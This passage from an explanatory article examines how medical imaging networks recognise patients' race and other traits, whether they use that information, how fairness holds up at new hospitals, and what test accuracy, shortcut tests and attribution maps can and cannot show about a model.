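| Body-mass index (weight relative to height) | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.4% |
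| Diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1% |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 | 10% |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size | 0.65 | 0.99 | 3% |

The last column is a rough calculation that does not come from the paper. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, each AUC corresponds to an effect size d, and d² adds up across independent cues. An AUC of 0.65 gives d² = 0.30 and an AUC of 0.99 gives d² = 10.8, so by this measure the four facts in the bottom row provide about 3% as much information as the network found in the images.

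The networks reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes, so they did not need differences in weight. Body-mass index does, however, leave out how fat and muscle are distributed. The networks did not need visible disease either, since on X-rays with no recorded abnormality the AUC was 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients. A network trained on data in which every race had the same mix of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well with that conclusion. The main text does not discuss why the AUC was lower. Balancing data usually means discarding some, so a smaller training set may be part of the reason.

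The researchers then altered the images themselves.

- **Bone.** Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. Clipping the brightest parts of the image left the AUC at about 0.95, so the networks did not need them. Some bone may have remained visible.
- **Overall brightness.** The average brightness of an image gave an AUC of only 0.50.
- **Coarse and fine detail.** Networks did well on images with only coarse detail until the blurring became severe. They also did well on images with only fine detail, including some that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.
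- **Resolution.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images at least 160 pixels square and was better than chance even at 4 pixels square.
- **Regions.** The researchers divided each X-ray into nine parts. Removing any one part made little difference, and a single part was usually almost as good as the whole image.
- **Equipment.** Networks trained on images from one type of machine, or from one hospital site, could still recognise race.

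These tests remove one thing at a time. If the same information is present in many places and at many levels of detail, removing one copy leaves others. The tests therefore show that no single part of the image is necessary, but they can't identify the feature.

When the model was given only a ninth of the X-ray, the AUC usually barely fell from 0.98. This suggests that the unnamed feature affects the whole image at once, as the make-up of the body's tissues or the way a machine processes contrast would, although nobody has confirmed either. If the signal were instead a sum of many weak, independent cues spread evenly over the X-ray, a ninth of the image would contain a ninth of the cues, and the AUC should fall to about 0.75.

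### Partial explanations

Later researchers have looked for the answer in how hospitals take X-rays. *RadDiff* (2026) cites work by Lotter, who found that differences in how the images are taken can make a network rate patients of some races as less abnormal. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) report in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate cutoff score for each X-ray view (the direction in which the beam passes through the chest). This helps explain unequal errors in diagnosis, but it does not show how much of a network's ability to recognise race comes from the view.

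*RadDiff* describes a system that compares two sets of X-rays and puts the differences into words. After comparing X-rays of White and Asian patients, the researchers concluded that race prediction relies mostly on non-biological cues. This conclusion goes further than the method supports, because describing a difference between two sets of images does not measure how much a network depends on that difference.

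In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, researchers predicted race from magnetic resonance images of the heart with very high accuracy. Accuracy stayed high when they removed the heart from the images but fell when they cropped the images tightly around it. Attribution maps marked fat under the skin and image artefacts. Experts can name both features, but the maps alone don't establish how much each contributes.

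Networks can also infer something about a patient's finances from a chest X-ray. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those with public insurance, which in the United States mainly covers people who are poor or over 65. They excluded patients aged 65 or over and X-rays that showed a recorded abnormality or a medical device. The best network had an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. With randomly assigned labels, the AUC fell to 0.50.

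This signal is far weaker than the one for race, and known characteristics explain only part of it. Age, race and sex together gave an AUC of at most 0.59, which is about a fifth of the signal on the scale used above. Chen and colleagues sorted ages into only three bands, so a network that can estimate exact age might extract more information from it. Race seems to matter little, since a network trained only on White patients in MIMIC-CXR still reached an AUC of 0.70.

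Chen and colleagues suspect that poverty leaves marks on the body through diet, stress and untreated illness. They note that the result was strongest in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital, so differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation. But Zech and colleagues found that two departments of one hospital used different scanners. Insurance may affect which department a patient visits. Nobody has measured how much of the signal comes from the body and how much from the equipment.

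### Encoded information and used information

A network can encode a fact about a patient, such as race, without using it in a diagnosis. The network encodes the fact if someone could work it out from the numbers inside the network. It uses the fact if changing only that information would change the diagnosis.

Researchers use a probe to test whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race. They freeze the network's weights and replace its last layer with a new one, which they train to predict race from the same features. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Gichoya and colleagues' paper, reported an AUC of 0.86 for such a probe.

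*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why a probe that predicts a patient's group from a network's features does not show that the network uses that information to detect disease. The probe and the original last layer can combine the same features in different ways. For example, the last layer might add two features, f₁ and f₂, to get a disease score, while the probe subtracts one from the other to predict the patient's group.

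| Patient | f₁ | f₂ | Disease score, f₁ + f₂ | Probe score, f₁ − f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, group A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sick, group B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Healthy, group A | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Healthy, group B | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

The probe identifies the group every time, yet the disease score is identical for both groups. Even a perfect probe can therefore occur when the diagnosis doesn't depend on group membership. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. The probe's success doesn't show whether the last layer uses race, although failure would have made that very unlikely.

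*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports probes of three networks trained to measure breast density. The probes predicted patients' race from the networks' features with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, and the results did not differ substantially according to whether the training images included patients of different races. A network trained on patients of only one race could not have learned a link between race and density, but its features still carried information about race.

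Testing whether a network uses the information it encodes about patients requires an intervention. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified the part of a network's features that a linear formula could predict from a patient's race. They subtracted that part, retrained the last layer and measured how much worse the network diagnosed ten conditions. They did the same for 23 other characteristics. The table gives averages over six networks.

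| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, but their diagnoses depended at least ten times as much on heart failure. This makes medical sense because heart failure causes several of the conditions the networks were meant to detect.

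The test has two limits. It removes only what a linear formula can find, and a more flexible probe still recovered race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91. The last layer was also retrained, so although the result shows how little the diagnosis needed the race signal, the original last layer might still have given it some weight.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many networks on the same tasks with different settings and measured each network's fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the network misses disease. Networks that encoded more about a characteristic tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs and 0.82 for age in deciding whether an X-ray was normal. *Detecting shortcut learning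 for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Brown and colleagues, also relies on the correlation between encoding and fairness.

We would expect such correlations if networks used the information, but the correlations don't prove that they do. Some settings may instead make a network both encode more information of every kind and spread its errors less evenly across groups. Results for age are also a poor guide to race, because ageing changes the heart and lungs in ways a good diagnosis should take into account.

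### The argument that the finding is dangerous

Banerjee and colleagues, including the medical AI researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, see an "enormous risk" for every use of AI in medical imaging. Their argument has five steps, each of which has drawn an objection.

1. Networks learn to recognise race so easily that many medical models can probably do it. Probes support this, but the mammography study suggests that race information can end up in a network's features without the network having learned anything about race. Its presence says more about the images than about how models make diagnoses.

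2. Medical models already make different mistakes for different groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, examined how often models falsely declare a patient healthy, and the rate was higher for Black patients, among others. Glocker and colleagues reply that the groups in the test data also differed in age and in how common disease was. On CheXpert, their own model declared 23% of abnormal X-rays of Black patients normal, compared with 20% for White patients. Once they had matched the groups on age and disease rates, both figures were 20%. But the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients than in White patients (72% against 78%).

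3. The ability to recognise race gives models a direct way to reproduce existing inequalities. This is the weakest step. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but they did not test whether removing it would change any diagnosis. Kim and colleagues did run such a test, and the change was tiny. Yang and colleagues' correlations keep the possibility open.

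4. Radiologists cannot see race in an image, so they would not notice if a model misdiagnosed patients because of it. A radiologist who checks the image may still notice that the model has missed a case of pneumonia. What the radiologist cannot see is that the missed cases are mostly from one group. A hospital can find that out by comparing error rates, provided it records patients' race, and Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits themselves.

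5. Nobody can remove the information from the images, because it is everywhere in them. That seems to be true of the methods that Gichoya and colleagues tried. But developers can also try to remove it from a network's features during training, or change the cutoff score.

The objections weaken the claim that models perform unequally because they recognise race. They are much weaker evidence that the models are safe, because a missed diagnosis harms the patient whatever the cause.

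### Whether fairness lasts at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues tested several ways of making networks fairer. One of them, adversarial training against demographic information, uses a second network that tries to guess the patient's group from the first network's features. The first network learns to diagnose disease while making the second one fail. (It shares only part of its name with the adversarial training that protects networks against altered images.)

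This worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best of the corrected networks closed this gap with a similar AUC. However, among networks that judged whether an X-ray was normal, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease had larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched reality.

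The researchers then took networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on images from other hospitals. A network's overall accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. For five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals, and for three more the correlation was positive but weak.

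A network trained on CheXpert wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the same network's error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. The new images of women were harder for it to classify than those of men.

Removing demographic information helped on average. Over 42 comparisons at new sites, adversarial training produced smaller fairness gaps than ordinary training or the other methods. Choosing the network that encoded the least about patients' groups also worked better than choosing the one that had been fairest in Boston. These results provide little evidence about race, because only eight of the 42 comparisons involved it. All eight used CheXpert, since the other four outside collections did not record race.

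Kim and colleagues' more recent results are less encouraging. Subtracting the race signal from a network's features only reduced the average difference in AUC between White, Black, Asian and other patients from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues changed networks that were already trained and compared AUCs, which do not depend on a cutoff. Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks and compared error rates at a fixed cutoff, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

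The cutoff matters a great deal. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at the two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, they found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC for any model. But the false alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. The figures below are for a typical model among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40.

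| Patients under 40 | Disease detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 28% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 50% | 13% |

The models gave Hispanic patients fewer false alarms but also missed more of their disease. This happens when one group's scores are lower overall, because a shared cutoff is then stricter for that group. Differences in X-ray view and age explain at most part of the racial difference in false alarms. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients of similar age with the same view at the same hospital, the difference was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. The lack of a significant difference in AUC is only weak evidence that AUC is equal across groups, because a typical test on MIMIC-CXR could detect only differences above about 0.08.

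Changing what the networks learned had almost no effect on the gap in false alarms. The typical gap within a hospital was 9.2 percentage points for publicly available networks, 9.6 for networks trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and 9.3 for a network with random weights in which only the last layer was trained. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the cutoff for each group before retraining a model, although they have not tested whether separate cutoffs would remove the gap without harming anyone.

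## What test accuracy proves about a model

A hospital that looked only at the AUCs of Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray models would not learn that a typical one missed more disease in young Hispanic patients. But when experts cannot name the features a network uses, test scores are most of what anyone has to go on. The case for relying on them runs roughly like this:

1. The model gave the right answer for 95% of the test cases.
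2. The test cases were independent of the training cases.
3. Future cases will resemble the test cases.
4. The average holds for the kind of patient at hand.
5. The labels record what doctors need to know.
6. The model therefore has about a 95% chance of being right about this patient.

None of these steps involves the model's features. If the premises are true, the conclusion holds equally for a network nobody understands and a written formula. Naming a feature matters to this argument only if the name helps someone discover a false premise.

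### Independent test cases

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a test score as a kind of contract about average performance on future cases from the same source as the training data. Statistics gives the terms. If a model gets a share p of n independent test cases right, then in about 95% of such tests its true accuracy on that source lies within

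p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Korot and colleagues' network scored 86.5% on 1,287 retinal photographs, with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. The real margin is somewhat wider if some patients contributed photographs of both eyes, because two eyes of one person are not independent cases.

The test cases also have to be new to the developers. Suppose a team tries 20 models on the same 500 test cases, and each has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 88% on average, by luck. A team that uses these scores to choose a model and then reports the 88% should still expect 85% on new cases.

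### Future cases that resemble the test

Researchers can seldom check a model on every case it could meet, but Gupta and Adami found a setting where they could. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. An earlier project had tested all of the roughly 5.43 trillion programs that are nine instructions long, written in Avida's alphabet of 26 instructions, and found that exactly 36,171 can reproduce. In *Can AI Detect Life?* (2026), Gupta and Adami trained a small network to tell these replicators from randomly chosen programs that cannot reproduce. On 7,236 held-out programs, half of each kind, the network was 99.97% accurate, making two mistakes, both false alarms.

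The researchers then searched for programs that would fool the network. Each search began with a random program or with one instruction repeated nine times. They changed one instruction at a time and kept the change if the network's confidence that the program was a replicator rose. In all 1,560 searches the confidence reached 100% within about 150 tries, and none of the resulting programs could reproduce. Most were three or four instructions away from the nearest real replicator, so the network had apparently learned roughly what replicators look like but not what makes them work. Six other kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, could also be fooled, though the random forest was slightly harder to fool.

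A life detector could be fooled on Mars even if nobody searches for rocks that fool it. *Artificial Intelligence is Easily Fooled in the Search for Life* (Gough, 2026) quotes Adami as saying that so many sequences can fool the system that the chance of meeting one is "substantial". The test results allow a rough check. The network gave two false alarms among 3,618 non-replicators, a rate of 0.055%. Across all 5.43 trillion programs, that rate would produce about 3 billion false alarms. Even if the network recognised every true replicator, only about one in 83,000 of its positive answers would be correct. Two errors are too few to fix the rate precisely, but even if the rate were ten times lower, only about one positive answer in 8,300 would be correct.

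In the test, 99.94% of positive answers were correct, because half the test programs were replicators. Future cases can therefore differ from the test cases just by containing a different proportion of replicators, even if none of the inputs are strange. Classifiers for detecting actual life have reached accuracies near 98% on chemical measurements of samples from Earth. Gupta and Adami say only that their results suggest a weakness in such classifiers. Nobody has yet tried the same search on them, and they work on chemical spectra rather than programs.

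### Averages and labels

A model that is right for 77% of one tenth of patients and 97% of the rest is right for 95% overall. That average is misleading for a patient in that tenth, and the error lies entirely in premise 4. Korot and colleagues' network had a gap almost this large between eyes with and without damage at the fovea.

A test cannot detect errors in the labels it uses to score a model. If 10% of the labels are mistaken, a model that detected disease perfectly would score 90%, while one that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score higher. Labels that come from measurements have a similar problem. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) describes a study in which four laboratories tested the same catalyst to see how much their results varied. A model trained on pooled results could mistake a difference in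 procedure for a difference between catalysts, and a test that used labels from the same laboratories would count those mistakes as correct.

### Different models with the same score

Even if every premise holds at the hospital that ran the test, the score does not determine which model the developers trained. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source.

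A small invented example shows how this happens. At one clinic, doctors draw an ink ring around every mole with a ragged border and around no others. Let b be +1 for a ragged border and −1 for a smooth one, and let k be +1 if there is a ring and −1 if there is none. Half the moles are cancerous, and a ragged border matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. A simple network computes

log-odds of cancer = w₁ · b + w₂ · k.

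In this clinic's photographs, b and k are always equal, so only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. The loss is lowest when the sum is ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so training changes them by equal amounts at every step, and the difference between them stays at its random initial value.

| | Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Trained weights (w₁, w₂) | Accuracy at the clinic | Accuracy where nobody draws rings |
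|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.6, −0.2 | 1.5, 0.7 | 90% | 90% |
| Second network | −0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.5 | 90% | 50% |

Without a ring, k is −1. The first network gives a ragged mole log-odds of 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 and still classifies it as cancerous. The second network gives the same mole −0.8, so it classifies every mole as harmless and misses every cancer. No amount of further testing at the first clinic would distinguish the two networks.

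D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized networks for recognising images, diagnosing from medical images, processing language and predicting risk from health records. They trained copies that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. The copies scored alike on the usual test but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the usual test leaves out. For example, networks that detected eye disease caused by diabetes varied more in their results on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the usual test photographs.

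They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use the shortcut. Ink can cause that kind of failure too. In a real case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the photographs did not show. If so, the ink carried information found nowhere else in the picture, and ignoring it would have made the network less accurate. When a failure is structural, identically trained networks should all fail in the same way. If the process is underspecified, they fail in different ways, and there may be a network that scores equally well without using the shortcut.

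A developer might retrain a network with a new seed after a hospital has checked it thoroughly. Even if the retrained network passes the same accuracy test, the hospital's other checks may no longer apply.

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described how different models can predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A researcher who wants to predict something from the best five of 30 measurements has 142,506 sets to choose from. Several may predict almost equally well, and each could lead to a different conclusion about which measurements matter. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He worried that people would take the explanation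 drawn from one model as the truth. D'Amour and colleagues add that such models can behave differently once conditions change, which matters even to someone who has no interest in explanations.

### Two networks and a titanium alloy

Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a clear case that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University reported in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. The task was to estimate how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, was in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta.

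Materials scientists do this by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law,

nλ = 2d · sin θ,

where n is a whole number. Alpha and beta have different spacings, so they produce peaks at different angles, and the relative strength of the peaks indicates the proportions of the two forms. These peaks are the features that an expert would use.

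Mehdi and colleagues compared two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They trained one further on simulated diffraction patterns, then fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns. Both were highly accurate on conventional tests, but the network trained without simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the diffraction peaks.

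Robustness tests and attention maps, which are similar to attribution maps, distinguished them. The robustness tests are more direct evidence because they measure what the network does. Extra noise leaves the positions and relative strengths of the peaks largely unchanged, so an estimate based on the peaks should remain accurate under moderate noise.

The simulations probably helped because a simulator computes the peaks from the proportions of the two forms but can add a background unrelated to them. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had earlier used simulated patterns of the same alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. In 250 real patterns, by contrast, the background could easily vary with the proportions. Heating the alloy, for instance, turns alpha into beta and also makes the atoms vibrate more, which scatters more X-rays between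 the peaks. Whether or not that happened here, a network that uses the background could stay accurate as long as the laboratory kept its equipment and procedure the same. Its test score was valid for a narrower range of conditions than the same score for the other network.

### Tests that need no name for the feature

The most familiar of these tests is external validation, in which developers try a model on data from institutions or periods that supplied none of its training data. It can reveal that a model has learned something local without anyone knowing what. The number of institutions matters more than people often assume. If a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, then testing it on n patients spread evenly over k hospitals estimates its average accuracy with a standard error of

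√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/n).

If accuracy averages 85% and its standard deviation between hospitals (τ) is 5 percentage points, testing on 10,000 patients at one hospital gives a standard error of 5.0 points, while testing on 1,000 patients spread over ten hospitals gives 1.9. This assumes the hospitals are a random sample, but those that share data for research may be better equipped than others. External validation also misses any shortcut that works at the new sites, as a patient's sex may have done in the COVID-19 networks.

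Developers can also alter or delete parts of the input. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive test, which compares a model's outputs for two versions of one case that differ in a chosen way. If the output changes when the edit should not affect the diagnosis, something is wrong. Developers can cover up a patch of an image without knowing what it contains. But a single deletion reveals little if the feature is spread across the image, as information about race is in chest X-rays. Grey squares and pasted patches also produce images unlike any the network has trained on, so a changed output may be a reaction to the edit itself.

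Training several copies with different seeds adds little effort to either test. If all the copies do equally badly at a new hospital, the training data probably favour a shortcut. If their results there vary widely, that suggests underspecification, and the developers may be able to choose a better copy using data from outside the original source. Close agreement at the hospital that supplied the training data doesn't rule out a shortcut, because all the copies may have learned the same one.

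Tests by subgroup address premise 4 directly, but they need many more cases than a test of the average. With 100 patients in a group and an accuracy of 77%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Combining traits leaves even fewer patients in each group. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, so a test set of 10,000 patients has fewer than ten per group on average. Developers also cannot test groups defined by a trait that nobody recorded, and the model may fail for one of those groups.

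Monitoring in use is the only one of these tests that covers the cases the model actually receives, but it is slow. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% with reasonable confidence, a hospital needs about 150 cases in which it has learned the correct answer, which takes about seven months at five such cases a week. Those cases may also be unrepresentative. If doctors order further tests only when the model reports disease, they will discover the false alarms but not most of the missed cases. And if treatment prevents the outcome the model predicted, a correct warning will look like an error.

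### Locating a shortcut that people cannot see

External validation may show that a model relies on a shortcut without showing where in the image the shortcut is. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR to locate shortcuts. It is meant to work even if people cannot see the shortcut, but it needs a suspected attribute to test, such as the patient's sex. It can be applied, for example, to a network that detects fluid around the lungs.

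1. Take the network under test and train two others. One detects fluid, using data in which fluid is about equally common in men and women. The other uses the same data to recognise the patient's sex.
2. Make an attribution map for every test image from each of the three networks.
3. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their average importance in each map.
4. Combine the maps of each network by taking each region's median rank, which gives one ranking per network.
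5. Measure how closely the three rankings agree.

If the network under test ranks the regions much as the sex network does, it may be using the same information. Some agreement is harmless, since both tasks may involve the chest wall. A partial correlation allows for this by removing what the balanced network can account for. Let r₁ be the correlation between the tested network's ranking and the sex network's, r₂ that between the tested and the balanced network's, and r₃ that between the sex and the balanced network's. Then

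partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ · r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)).

With invented values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.38, so more than a third of the apparent resemblance disappears.

Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations were stable when they changed the random seed, and varied with how strongly the suspected attribute was linked to the label in the training data. When the researchers dimmed the suspect regions in test images, the gap for the worst-served group shrank. That intervention is better evidence than the correlations, which the researchers say only suggest that a network relies on a region. Two networks can use the same region for different reasons, and OSCAR has little to locate when a signal is spread over the whole image. It also cannot find a shortcut connected with something that nobody recorded.

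### Training against unstable features

Developers would rather prevent a network from learning shortcuts than look for them afterwards. One idea is to train on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and keep only features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Let Φ be the part of the network that computes features, w the weights of the last layer, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. The method looks for the Φ and w that make

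R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + …

as small as possible, on the condition that no other w would give a lower loss with the same Φ in any single environment. A mark that deserves a large weight at one hospital and none at another fails this condition, while a lung sign that deserves the same weight everywhere passes. The condition is hard to impose exactly, so in practice the method adds a penalty in each environment:

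Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ with respect to w)².

The slope is zero if w is already the best choice for that environment. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight.

Invariant risk minimization can work only if the shortcut's relation to the label differs between the training environments. If every hospital uses a portable scanner to X-ray its sickest patients in bed, signs of that scanner predict illness everywhere, and the method won't rule them out. Results in practice have also been disappointing. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a set of tests in which networks train on some environments and are tested on a new one. Across seven image datasets, when every method was tuned with equal care, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised methods, including invariant risk minimization. Earlier reports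 of progress may partly have reflected poorer tuning of the ordinary networks.

Other methods try to separate the features for the diagnosis from those for a known confounder, such as sex. This is called disentanglement. Müller and Berens compared several versions in 2026. Most of them split the network's features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and minimise

loss on both predictions + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂.

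The versions differ in how they measure dependence. Müller and Berens tested them on handwritten digits with thick or thin strokes, on chest X-rays with sex as the confounder, and on retinal scans with an artificial confounder. The methods improved performance when the confounder and label were strongly linked in the training data. Combining disentanglement with rebalancing worked best, and took about as much computation as rebalancing alone. Rebalancing repeats examples of under-represented combinations of confounder and label, such as sick women, until the confounder no longer predicts the label. Networks with similar accuracy also differed in how well they had separated the two kinds of information, so accuracy again did not fully show what they had learned.

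*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a closely related method that can handle several confounders at once. The researchers trained networks to tell younger people's brain scans from older people's. In the training data, one age group was 90% one sex and 90% from one study, and the other group was 90% the other sex and 90% from a second study. The researchers then tested the networks on scans in which these links between age, sex and study were the same, reversed or absent.

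| Training method | Same links | Links reversed | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| MIMM-X without automatic balancing of its loss terms | 94.2% | 33.2% | 69.0% |

Plain training scored highest on the usual kind of test but did far worse than guessing when the links were reversed. MIMM-X's accuracy varied least across the tests, which Fay and colleagues count as the best generalisation, but rebalancing was nearly five percentage points more accurate on scans with no links. In a similar experiment on chest X-rays, the two methods were almost equally accurate with the links reversed (70.3% and 70.4%, against 42.6% for plain training). The main drawback of rebalancing was the larger training set, which more than tripled in size in the brain experiment.

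The last row of the table shows why it is hard to choose the settings for any such method, a difficulty Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also stressed. A team that chose between the two versions of MIMM-X by ordinary test accuracy would pick the one that scored 94.2%, which had learned the shortcut. To choose correctly, the team needs test data in which the link is weaker or reversed, which it can assemble only if it knows which link to break.

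These results are compatible with DomainBed, which tested networks in new environments without labels for a particular confounder. Fay and colleagues, like Müller and Berens, studied strong shortcuts they had identified beforehand. Developers can often identify sex or the make of scanner as possible shortcuts in the same way, because hospitals record both, even if nobody can describe the traces they leave in an image. But developers would have been unlikely to suspect background texture before the robustness tests on the titanium alloy.

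## Finding names for learned features after training

If someone had told the titanium researchers that one of their networks was using background texture, they would have known what to vary in a test. Researchers therefore try to work out what a network's features respond to once training has finished. A description can sound right and still be wrong, so it needs checking, and three tests are useful for this:

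- Prediction: people who have the description can predict how the feature or the model will respond to new inputs.
- Intervention: changing the feature inside the network, and nothing else, changes the output as the description implies.
- Teaching: a person who has learned the description can find the feature in new examples and use it.

A description can pass one test and fail another. Kim and colleagues could predict a patient's race from their networks' features, so "race" passed the prediction test. But removing that information barely changed any diagnosis, so "race" was a poor explanation of how the networks detect disease.

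### Attribution maps

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe two common ways of making an attribution map. Researchers can cover patches of an image with grey squares and record how much the output changes. Or they can use back-propagation. With the weights fixed, almost the same calculation that guides training gives

importance of a pixel = change in output / small change in that pixel.

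Both methods can miss a feature that appears twice. Suppose an X-ray has two marks, either of which is enough to make a network report disease:

score = the smaller of 1 and a + b,

where a and b are 1 if the marks are present and 0 if they are not. With both marks present, removing either one leaves the score at 1, and so does changing either one slightly. The map would show neither mark as important, although removing both would bring the score down to 0. Gichoya and colleagues may have faced this problem when they removed one part of a chest X-ray at a time and the network could still recognise race.

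Adebayo and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that certain kinds of saliency map barely change when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes cannot show what the trained network learned. It can still look convincing because it may follow the outlines of organs, which are in the image whatever the network computes. Other kinds do change, but that shows only that they depend on the weights.

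Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, that some popular methods can do no better than guessing when people use them to infer how a model will behave. These methods compare the output for an image with the output for a baseline, such as a black picture, and divide the difference among the pixels. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a region brightens from black to its actual level, but falls if the region brightens further. The region gets full credit for the rise, so a reader would wrongly expect more brightness to raise the output.

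People also find attribution maps hard to use. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each captioned with the object's name. The researchers tested two networks with only the caption or only the object present, and established that one relied on the caption and the other on the object. They then showed attribution maps to 50 people online and asked which network relied on which. Only 52% answered correctly, when guessing would give 50%. When people saw scores for "caption" and "object" instead of maps, they were almost always right. The scores made the task much easier because the researchers had already picked out the two possible answers.

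A map shows where a feature is but not what it is, as with the optic disc in Poplin and colleagues' maps. Someone still has to propose a feature at that location and measure it.

A map can make that search much shorter. In *Deep learning with reflection high-energy electron diffraction images to predict cation ratio*, Harris, Gemperline and colleagues (2025) grew 31 thin films of strontium titanate with different proportions of strontium and titanium. They trained a network to predict the strontium share from the streaks that electrons make when they scatter off a film's surface. The maps mostly marked two streaks and barely marked the bright one in the centre. The researchers measured the two streaks by hand and found that the ratio of their brightness and the ratio of their distances from the centre both varied with the strontium share, a correlation they describe as previously unknown.

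Other laboratories can now measure those ratios without a network, so the description should be easy to teach. However, the correlations come from the same 31 films the researchers used to build the network, so they need checking on new films. It is also unclear how much the network relies on the ratios. A direct test would be to edit the brightness of one streak and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

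### Concept vectors

A doctor is more likely to ask whether a network responds to chest drains than whether it responds to a certain pixel. Yeh and colleagues explain how concept vectors can answer the doctor's question.

1. Collect some X-rays that show a chest drain and some that do not.
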